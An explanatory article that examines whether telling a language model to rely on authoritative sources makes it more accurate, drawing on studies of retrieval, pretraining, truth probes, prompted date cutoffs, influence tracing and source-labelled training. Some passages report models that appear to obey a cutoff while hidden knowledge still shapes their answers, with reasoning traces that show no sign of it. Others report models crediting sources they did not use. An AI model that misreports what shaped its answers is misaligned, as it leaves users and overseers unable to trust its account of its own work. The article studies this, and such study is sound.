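# Does telling a language model to use authoritative sources make it more accurate?

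## What the instruction asks for and where it could act

A source instruction is a phrase in a prompt that tells a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's answers, which sources to rely on. It may name them ("use the FDA and the Mayo Clinic") or only describe them ("use peer-reviewed research"). Many users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude believe that a source instruction makes the answers more accurate. This is plausible, because people who look things up in good reference works make fewer mistakes than people who repeat what they saw on a forum. But a language model may answer without looking anything up, so whether the same holds for it depends on what the instruction can change.

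### The advice in circulation

Consumer guides word the instruction in several ways. SlashGear's *How To Force AI Tools To Use High-Quality Sources* offers readers a prompt that the technology site generated with ChatGPT. The prompt begins "base your response only on" the work of reputable technology publications and lists them, with SlashGear first. It excludes "unsourced blogs, SEO content, forums, or social media posts" (SEO content is text written to rank high in search engines) and tells the model to say plainly when good sources are scarce. SlashGear says such prompts make "a worldly difference in the quality and reliability of responses", but adds that ChatGPT and Gemini both cited Reddit at times, especially as a conversation grew longer.

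Tom's Guide's *I use the ‘citation first’ prompt on ChatGPT* gives another wording, which the user pastes in before the real question: "If you make any factual claims, attach a source for it." The sources should be "official documents, academic papers or original reporting", and ChatGPT should say when it can't verify something from a credible source. The article says this forces the chatbot to use only trustworthy material. Tom's Guide's *I test AI tools for a living* has a blunter version, "Answer using only verified information." Both articles rely on their writers' own experience, and neither reports error counts with and without the prompt.

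Health advice is similar. Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, which also appeared in the May 2026 issue of *Consumer Reports On Health*, recommends telling the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals, then opening the links and talking to a doctor. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Guidance and best practices for using AI* (2026) gives the reason: information from vetted sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Mayo Clinic "is more likely to be accurate". That claim about the sources is hard to dispute, but the popular belief also depends on the chatbot using them when told to and reporting them correctly.

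### How a model comes by an answer

Developers build a language model by having it predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that likely continuations score higher the next time. After training on a great many sentences, the model can assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by picking one token after another. OpenAI says the weights record patterns and don't store copies of the documents, although models can reproduce some passages that occur very often in their training text.

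Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text, which they note inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce false statements. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions. Without it, the model would simply continue a phrase like "use only reputable sources" as it would any other text.

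A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, also called parameters, without being given a document. Researchers call answering this way closed-book, as in an exam.

A chatbot with a search tool can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's manual for developers using its Claude models, the model either answers at once or outputs a search query. Software runs the query and adds the results to the model's context, the text from which it predicts what comes next. The model may output more queries before it writes an answer with links to the results it cites. In Anthropic's example, the query "claude shannon birth date" returns a Wikipedia page, which the answer cites. Retrieval lengthens the prompt without changing the model's weights, and uploading a document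 has much the same effect.

### Recall, search and weighing

Suppose a user asks a language model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for a healthy adult, which is usually 4 grams. The user adds, "Rely only on the FDA and major medical institutions." This instruction could affect what the model recalls from training, how it searches, or how much weight it gives to documents already in the prompt.

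When search is off, responses rest on what the model learned during training, as OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains. The same can happen with search on, since Anthropic lists "established facts" among the things Claude answers without searching, and a standard drug dose looks very much like one. When the model doesn't search, the instruction is just more text in the prompt, and it can only shift the probabilities of the words that follow. Perhaps sentences near "FDA" in the training text gave the right dose more often than forum posts did, and the shift helps. Or perhaps the answer now opens with "According to the FDA" but gives the same dose as before. Either way, the model has not consulted an FDA page. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes training data as a place where "citations and sources vanish", which is the main reason recall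 is hard to filter by source.

If the model can search the web, the instruction could act at more points, starting with whether the model searches at all. Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer* reports that Claude sometimes did not search even with the function on, so "use web search" had to be added to the prompt. Asking for FDA information might also trigger a search, in which case any improvement would come mostly from searching rather than from the choice of source.

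Next comes the wording of the query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. With the instruction in place, "paracetamol maximum daily dose" might become "FDA acetaminophen maximum daily dose". The provider receives the query and ranks pages by its own methods, so the user's preference reaches it only as far as the query expresses it. The model can then pass over a forum thread and open the agency's page. (Developers can also set a list of permitted domains, which software enforces whatever the model outputs. That is a different thing from a request in a prompt.)

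Now suppose the prompt contains three documents that disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. An FDA page gives a limit of 4 grams, the American label of an extra-strength Tylenol product gives 3 grams, and a forum post gives 6. The model can apply the instruction here because search results come with a web address and a title. Online Journalism Blog's *Using personalisation makes every AI chat less risky and more effective* (2026) suggests a permanent setting for such cases, telling the chatbot to evaluate all sources for "recency, authority and independence" and "prefer those sources which score more highly". The model can easily mark down the forum post, but ranking by reputation does little to settle the disagreement between the FDA page and the Tylenol label. Both are respectable sources, and the manufacturer chose a more cautious limit. The model would have to explain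 why the figures differ.

Weighing sources can help only if a good page is in the prompt, and it gets there only if the model searches or the user supplies it. Readers often can't tell from the finished answer which of these steps the instruction affected, if any.

### Four outcomes that resemble accuracy

An answer such as "No more than 4 grams a day, according to the FDA" can be true, match a document, carry a valid citation and sound authoritative, but it can also do any of these without the others.

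Most users want the instruction to produce true answers. Researchers call this factuality and measure it with questions whose answers they have already established. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of parametric knowledge, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its creators removed questions for which sources pointed to more than one answer, and numerical questions for which sources differed by more than 5% from the recorded figure. A score therefore measures agreement with answers that reference works have settled. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) requires a supporting Wikipedia page for every answer in its closed-book test. If someone gave a search-equipped model the same questions, an instruction to rely on Wikipedia would have an advantage that it would not have on topics where Wikipedia is wrong.

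Grounding is agreement with a given text or body of texts, whether or not those texts are accurate. Cheng and colleagues test it separately, with prompts that contain a document and an instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Judge models then check the response against the document. A model given a leaflet with a misprinted dose can pass such a test by repeating the misprint. *Orbit AI* (2026), on question answering inside companies, uses "faithfulness" to mean support by the available evidence and notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect. "Hallucination" is ambiguous in the same way. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, but mention another common definition, which is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

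*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) usefully sorts each claim in an answer by whether it came from the supplied text and whether it is correct. A claim from the text is either faithful to it or a misreading, and a claim from outside the text is either correct recall or a hallucination. If a model obeys an instruction to use only the supplied text, it makes neither kind of outside claim, so the instruction can also remove correct information.

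Citations need to be checked separately. OpenAI lists references to non-existent sources among ChatGPT's possible errors, so someone has to confirm that the cited work exists and that it supports the sentence. The usual measures are citation recall, the share of statements that the cited passages support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement beside them. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) traces the automated versions of both measures to a benchmark called ALCE, and notes that a correct answer can carry citations that do not support it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) is stricter and requires the model to have used the cited document. If a model recalls "4 grams" from training and then attaches an FDA link from a search, the citation is real and relevant, but the model did not use it to produce the answer.

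*Verified Misguidance* (2026) distinguishes the standing of a cited source from an answer's fidelity to that source. A response can faithfully report a bad forum post. When SlashGear looked at whether the publications it had listed were among ChatGPT's sources, it was checking the sources' standing and the chatbot's compliance. This check did not test the answers themselves.

Finally, the instruction could change the answer's tone. "According to FDA guidelines" sounds dependable whether or not any guideline supports the claim, and OpenAI warns users that "Confidence isn't reliability". Checking answers against a key doesn't measure tone, so researchers measure its effect by asking readers how much they trust what they read. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar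 tested whether a conversational manner affects trust in a chatbot that gives out misinformation. A user who judges a source instruction by how much better the answers seem is informally measuring the same thing.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether a source instruction raises accuracy, a researcher must ask the same version of the same model the same questions with and without the instruction, and mark both sets of answers against the same key. The model must also have the same tools each time. Cheng and colleagues gave every model in their search test the same search engine and the same description of it, because performance depends heavily on the engine. It also helps to log which runs included a search. If the instruction works mostly by causing more searches, the researcher should compare it with the prompt "search the web first", which doesn't mention sources.

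Only the source phrase should differ between the two conditions, which is difficult with the prompts in the guides because they combine it with other requests. The citation-first prompt from Tom's Guide asks for good sources, a citation for every claim and a note when verification fails. Any of these requests could cause a change in accuracy.

The request to admit not knowing is the hardest to score, because it encourages the model to decline questions. In an invented example, a model without the instruction answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. With it, the model answers 55 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 25. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 55% across all questions but rises from 60% to 73% across those it attempts. Haas and colleagues combine these two percentages in a harmonic mean, the F1 score, which here rises from 60 to about 63. Kalai and colleagues complain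 that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule the instruction would appear to do harm, even though it halved the number of wrong answers and most people would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one about, say, a drug dose.

One run per question is too few, because generation is partly random and the same question can produce different answers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) raises the same concern about which sources a system cites when someone repeats a query. A single good answer after adding the prompt could be luck. A researcher needs many questions and several runs of each, including some late in long conversations, where SlashGear noticed its prompt becoming less effective.

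Such a test measures only the instruction's combined effect. Researchers need a different set-up to isolate each of the three possible effects. They can test how the model weighs sources by giving it a fixed set of documents with their sources visible. They can see how the instruction changes retrieval by running live search and logging every query and opened page. To test recall, they can turn search off and supply no documents, so that the instruction can act only on what the model learned in training.

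## Why a model answering from memory cannot filter by source

Suppose the model gets the paracetamol question again, with search off and no documents in the prompt. To follow "rely only on the FDA" literally, it would need a record of what it learned from the FDA, and standard pretraining doesn't leave one. Such an instruction might still help by steering the model toward the kind of text that reliable sources write.

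### How pretraining loses the source

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = − Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. To adjust the weights, the software computes the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss.

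Training does not specifically reward a model for keeping track of where a sentence came from. When an FDA page states a limit of 4 grams, training on that page makes the model more likely to produce "4" after similar words. The agency's name helps only if it appears in the text and makes the next words easier to predict. It often doesn't appear, because developers usually train on the body of a web page without its address.

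The documents also share the same weights. A forum post about paracetamol changes many of the weights that the FDA page changed, and the model keeps only the running total, much as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits produced it. The amount of text makes it even less plausible that the model stores each document separately. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 144 tokens for each of its 32 billion weights.

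Developers can train a model to link text to its source. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes extra training in which a model learns to predict each document's title from its text, and *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes attaching an identifier to each document. Ordinary pretraining includes neither step.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what a model learns when its documents disagree. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, and no more than chance in smaller ones. When the errors all followed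 one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. One narrower false rule did lose to the correct solution, for reasons the experiments don't explain. Pretraining can apparently filter out some scattered mistakes, but a myth that thousands of people repeat in the same form looks more like the consistent false rule.

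### How a prompt could help anyway

FDA pages and forum posts differ in vocabulary, spelling and layout. A model that predicts text well has to use those differences, because a formal opening usually has a formal continuation, so it can distinguish the two without an index of documents. An instruction to use authoritative sources could therefore make the model produce text like a medical reference work's, including the correct doses.

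This argument can be written as a mixture:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt) × P(answer | question, s), summed over source types s

How likely a model is to give a particular answer depends on how much weight the prompt puts on each type of source, such as encyclopedias or forums, and how likely that answer is when the model writes like that type of source.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that encyclopedic text is right 90% of the time and forum text 40%. If the model gives encyclopedic text a weight of 0.3 and forum text 0.7 when asked a plain question, it is right 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of the time. If an instruction to use authoritative sources changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time, although it has learned nothing new.

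The improvement equals the change in weight multiplied by the gap in accuracy, here 0.5 × 50 points = 25 points. This gain depends on the model having stored different answers for different source types. If it stored one blended answer, it is right 55% of the time in both an encyclopedic voice and a forum voice, and the instruction changes only the style. If the answers were partly blended, with accuracies of 62% in the encyclopedic voice and 52% in the forum voice, the same instruction would raise the total from 55% to only 60%.

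The effect of the instruction also depends on the starting weights. Post-training already teaches chatbots to write somewhat like reference works. If the encyclopedic weight is 0.8 before the user adds anything, even a perfect instruction can raise it by only 0.2, which adds 10 points with fully separate answers and 2 with the partial blend.

Researchers cannot measure these quantities directly in a real model, because it does not store what it learned from encyclopedias separately from what it learned from forums. They have instead looked for evidence that a model's answers change with the kind of text it is imitating.

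### Separate answers or one blend

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for separate answers in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that truthful writers share recognisable features, such as formality and agreement with certain facts, and that a model learns to represent these writers as a group, or "persona". The model can then infer from a prompt which persona would be writing and answer accordingly.

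They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. First they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model's answer would be true, using only the model's internal activations on the question before it began to answer. The probe's F1 score reached about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

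Next they trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it above 39%. Alpaca therefore seems to have learned something more general than new facts. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so it may just have learned to say "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

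That experiment changed the model's weights, which a user's prompt can't do. But Joshi and colleagues also put 20 true question-and-answer pairs in the prompt without changing the weights, and truthfulness again rose substantially. This is good evidence that context can make a model's answers more truthful, although 20 examples are a much stronger cue than the phrase "use reputable sources".

They also created artificial arithmetic data in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, op(3, 2) might equal 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version, some writers were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. Probes predicted truthfulness better in the first version, as the hypothesis requires. However, every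 equation began with a token naming its writer, which most web text lacks.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might track truth without such labels. The researchers found that, in a collection of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better if it assigns a higher probability to a false statement after another false one. In their small artificial model, a true first statement raised the probability the model gave to the correct next fact, while a false one made it spread probability more evenly across the possible answers.

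That result fits the blended case fairly well. The toy model stored one usual answer per subject, and the context changed how confidently it gave that answer. The false answers in its training data were random, so it had no rival answer to store. "True" also meant only "most frequent in the training data", and a popular myth can be the most frequent answer.

Other probe studies suggest that a model has no single internal setting for truth that an instruction could turn up. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes work across many kinds of true and false statement but do barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements got the negated versions backwards in some of a model's early layers and worked on them only in the middle layers.

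Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the two cases in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of details about each, for example one birth date in newspaper style and another in the style of a novel. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on both, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short, plain statements of each version. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability 63.9% of the time.

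When the test statements were written like a novel, the model's preference for the newspaper version was practically the same, at 64.8%. If the model had stored the details by style, those statements should have brought back the novel's version. On average, then, the model had a blend that leaned toward formal text, and the style of the prompt didn't change that.

However, the results behind this average differed widely between facts. With novel-style test statements, the model's preference for the newspaper's birth date fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, as we would expect if it stored answers separately by style, but its preference for the newspaper's version of the person's university subject rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. Models may therefore sometimes store answers by style. When the researchers added training data in which the novels agreed with most other texts, the model came to prefer the novels,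 so its lean toward formal text is not a preference for truth.

### Telling a model to forget everything after a date

Some researchers test how well models forecast by asking about past events and telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, so they don't have to wait years for the outcomes. This prompted knowledge cutoff is the closest parallel to telling a model without search to use authoritative sources, because both ask the model to use only part of what it learned in training. Compliance with a cutoff is also easier to check, since the researchers know when each event happened.

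Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, instructed models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and tested three kinds of forgetting. They used 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who was US president, 303 words that had gained new meanings, such as "TikTok", and 689 questions that depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as then scheduled, rather than in 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed them. On both sets of questions, a model succeeded if the instruction made it switch from one of two answers to the other. On the words, it succeeded if its definition moved closer to the old meaning.

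Across three models, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the indirect questions. The models could often leave out a fact when asked for it directly, but much less often when it affected the answer to a different question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, followed the instruction on about 70% of the indirect questions.

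These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions and the wording of the instruction. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, gave GPT-4o the same basic instruction on the indirect questions, but kept only those that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o changed its answer 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier test. They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events whose dates it knew had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The basic instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time. When the model first had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years, success rose to 89.5%, though about one answer in ten still failed.

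Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" let through less knowledge from after that date than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". They also found that a cutoff worked better when placed before the question than after it. A real date filter would give the same result for all of these prompts. The paper describes the model as "conditioned, not verified", meaning that the prompt influences what the model writes, but no step checks each fact against the date.

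The hardest test measures whether knowledge affects an answer without appearing in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. About 275 resolved after the latest cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and compared their Brier scores on the two sets. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

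The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between how well the models forecast the two sets of questions. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before then, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran later, scored 0.136. On questions too recent for either model's training data, the two scored about the same.

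The models' written reasoning rarely showed this. Reasoning models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. A difference between the tasks may explain why DeepSeek-R1 still did well on the indirect questions. On those, a model can work out that the Olympics "should" be in 2020 and choose that option. A forecast is a probability, which can drift toward the known outcome without any sentence in the trace that shows why.

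Leaks are sometimes visible in a model's answers. In *TEMPO* (2026), two models given a date instruction quoted closing prices from after the cutoff when ranking stocks, which resulted in leakage rates of 5.4% and 12.7%. The leaks also raised the apparent accuracy of one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B.

Sources are probably harder to filter than dates, because a model learns the year of an event along with the event but mostly doesn't learn which website a sentence appeared on. Gao and colleagues suspect that missing timestamps in the training data caused some of their failures, and missing source names should cause the same problem. However, a date cutoff requires the model to suppress information it has learned well, whereas "use the FDA" often leads to the answer that most documents give anyway. The success rates for date cutoffs therefore don't carry over directly to source instructions.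 But the forecasting result suggests that an answer can appear to follow the instruction while the excluded material still affects it.

### What tracing tools can recover

People who have the training data can look for the origins of an answer from outside the model. The tool OLMoTrace does this for the open OLMo models. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. An index sorted like a dictionary lets it process a typical answer in about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in training documents, and a user can open the original web address for most of them.

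A match between an answer and a training document doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, because thousands of other pages may state the same fact in different words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

Influence functions try to measure causes. They estimate how a model's loss on an answer would change if developers removed one training passage and trained the model again. Actually retraining for every passage would cost far too much, so researchers approximate the effect with gradients:

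influence(passage, answer) = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(passage)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Roughly, a passage scores high if learning it would change the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked all 365 million passages of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data by their influence on its answers. For 51.5% of the facts tested, the ten most influential passages included one that stated the fact. A keyword search found such a passage for 84.5%. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved passages, those from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from the keyword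 search. The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most affect the model.

In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the Ethiopian first name, without drawing on any document about Shumye's death.

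Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such methods in *Under the Influence* by removing text and retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The copy also lacked many sentences that mentioned only one half, if that half was rare. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the original text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. For each fact that only the full model had learned, they then looked at the ten most influential sentences. Of these sentences, 19% mentioned both halves and 66% mentioned one. Influence functions are approximate and the models were small, so the exact percentages may not hold for a modern chatbot. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow. Still, when a model puts a fact together from many sentences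 that don't state it, a source filter has no single document to accept or reject.

All of this evidence is outside the model. The influence index that Chang and colleagues built takes up 87 terabytes, while 8 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 16 gigabytes. When a chatbot answers a question, it has its weights and the text of the conversation, but not the training documents or an index of them. So if a user asks where it learned something, it produces the reply by predicting tokens, as it does with any other reply.

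Models do keep some information about whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model answers with a document in its prompt and then reports which of the two the answer came from. The researchers could change that report by altering values the model had stored while answering. But those values come from the current conversation and don't distinguish one training document from another.

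A model's reports of what influenced its answer can be poor, even when the material is in the current conversation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with tool outputs, labels such as "verified answer" and claims of expertise. When this material made no difference to the answer, the model still credited it about half the time. A user who asks a chatbot whether it relied only on the FDA therefore learns very little from a "yes".

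## Experiments that label sources during training

Ordinary pretraining leaves out source labels. Metadata conditioning adds them by starting each training document with a label such as its web domain. Researchers can then put a similar label in a prompt and test whether the answers improve. If a source cue can help any model that answers from memory, it should help one trained this way.

### Control codes

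The approach goes back to CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, *CTRL*, 2019). Each stretch of its training text began with a "control code" that named a source or a type of text, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or a Reddit forum, and many web pages also carried their full address. A user could then choose a code for the prompt. The model continued the words "A knife" as a scary story after the code "Horror" and as a customer's review of a kitchen knife after "Reviews".

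The codes changed the content as well as the style, but they did not ensure accuracy. The researchers made up CNN web addresses that ended in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and differed only in the year. When the year was 2014, the model wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and when it was 2018, about Donald Trump and Theresa May. For September 2007, it wrote a convincing CNN report in which George W. Bush met Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

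Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to find which code made a given sentence most likely:

P(code | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | code) × P(code)

The researchers gave every code the same starting probability. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three codes included a conspiracy forum and a science forum. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum was no longer in the top three. The researchers warn that the model doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones and has only learned which statements go with which domains. Competing claims often appear in the same domain, since people who debunk a claim have to repeat it.

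### Web addresses for 90% of training

The CTRL experiments mostly produced sample texts, whereas Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured scores in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, they put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the label but not to write it. For the last 10%, they left out the labels, because a model trained only on labelled documents did badly without them.

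On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five solved examples before each question and no address in the prompt, the label-trained model averaged 56.7% and a standard model averaged 55.7%. The standard model needed 50% more training text to match the label-trained model. Labels therefore helped the model learn even when later prompts didn't include them.

The researchers then put a fitting address in front of each benchmark's questions, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of elementary science questions.

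| Training | No address in the prompt | Fitting address in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| With addresses | 56.7% | 57.2% |

The address did almost nothing for the standard model, which resembles a chatbot trained on unlabelled text. It added half a point for the label-trained model, or roughly 5 more right answers in 1,000. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is hard to know how much of a half-point difference is chance. When they repeated the last tenth of a standard run with three different sets of data, the average score varied by only about 0.1 points, but this test doesn't capture variation from the first nine tenths.

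The averages also obscure the results on the two benchmarks that matter most here. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects, the address changed neither model's score. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the address www.factcheckfun.com raised the standard model's score from 35.2% to 37.1% and the label-trained model's from 38.5% to 40.1%, so training with labels didn't make the address any more useful on that test.

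The address mattered more when the prompt contained no solved examples, a set-up known as zero-shot. Gao and colleagues compared Fact Monster, a trivia website, with 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. They report these results for the label-trained model only:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
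| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Accuracy was 4.0 to 7.3 points higher with Fact Monster's address than with 4chan's. This is fairly good evidence that a source cue can change how many questions a model answers correctly from memory, if it was trained with such cues. But Fact Monster is a trivia site full of quiz questions, so its address may have cued the model to expect a quiz as much as to be correct. The biggest gain was on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday common sense more than facts people look up. The five solved examples in the main test also cue a model to expect a quiz, which may be why addresses added so little there.

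Web addresses had a clearer effect on tone. When the models wrote freely after en.wikipedia.org, both produced less toxic language, as measured by an automatic classifier, though the drop was larger for the label-trained model. A web address can therefore change how a standard model writes while barely changing its accuracy.

### Grouping or trust

Gao and colleagues made up addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com. These sites have no track record because they don't exist, so the label-trained model can only have responded to the words in their names. This is a reason not to say that the model trusts Fact Monster more than 4chan.

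They also tried replacing each site's address in the training data with a random string that stayed the same throughout. This model again averaged 56.7% when tested without labels in the prompt. Topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Keeping only the end of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The researchers conclude that labels speed up learning mainly by showing which documents belong together. They leave open whether the model also learns which groups are more useful.

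Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labeling sources during training can make a model more accurate, at least in an artificial setting. They trained models on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Because they had generated these facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

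Then they made seven-eighths of the training text "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The models still saw every useful fact 100 times, but stored as little as one-twentieth as much as they had without junk. With a special token before each useful biography, they stored half as much as they had without junk. A model with 100 million parameters would store roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the models with the token stored as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk, while those without the token stored a third as much.

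Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and say that models can detect by themselves which domains are rich in knowledge. However, the junk text in their experiments wasn't false. It did harm because it rarely repeated itself. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, even without a label. Putting a token on the junk worked as well as putting one on the useful text. The models were ranking text by how much they could learn from it, so they might also rank a conspiracy site highly if it made the same claims in every article.

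### Labels that state quality

If a web address mainly groups documents, a label that gives their quality might be a better guide. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters: the full address, the topic and format, and a quality score from a classifier that rated each page's educational value. They left the label off 10% of the text throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues used unlabeled text only at the end.

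Only the address improved the average score. With five solved examples in the prompt, the average on nine benchmarks was 46.7% for standard training, 47.8% for training with addresses, 46.7% with topics and 46.6% with quality scores. Without solved examples, even training with addresses averaged only 46.9%, and quality scores lowered the average to 45.8%. Fan and colleagues also tried the earlier recipe, which ends with training on plain text, and found no gain over standard training. They suggest that different data, models or testing software could explain this.

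They then put labels in the prompt. The label "Quality Score: 5", the top score, is the closest thing in these experiments to an instruction to use high-quality sources. It raised the average of the model trained on quality scores from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the standard model's 46.7%. A fitting address raised the address-trained model's average from 47.8% to 48.3%, the same half-point gain as in the earlier study.

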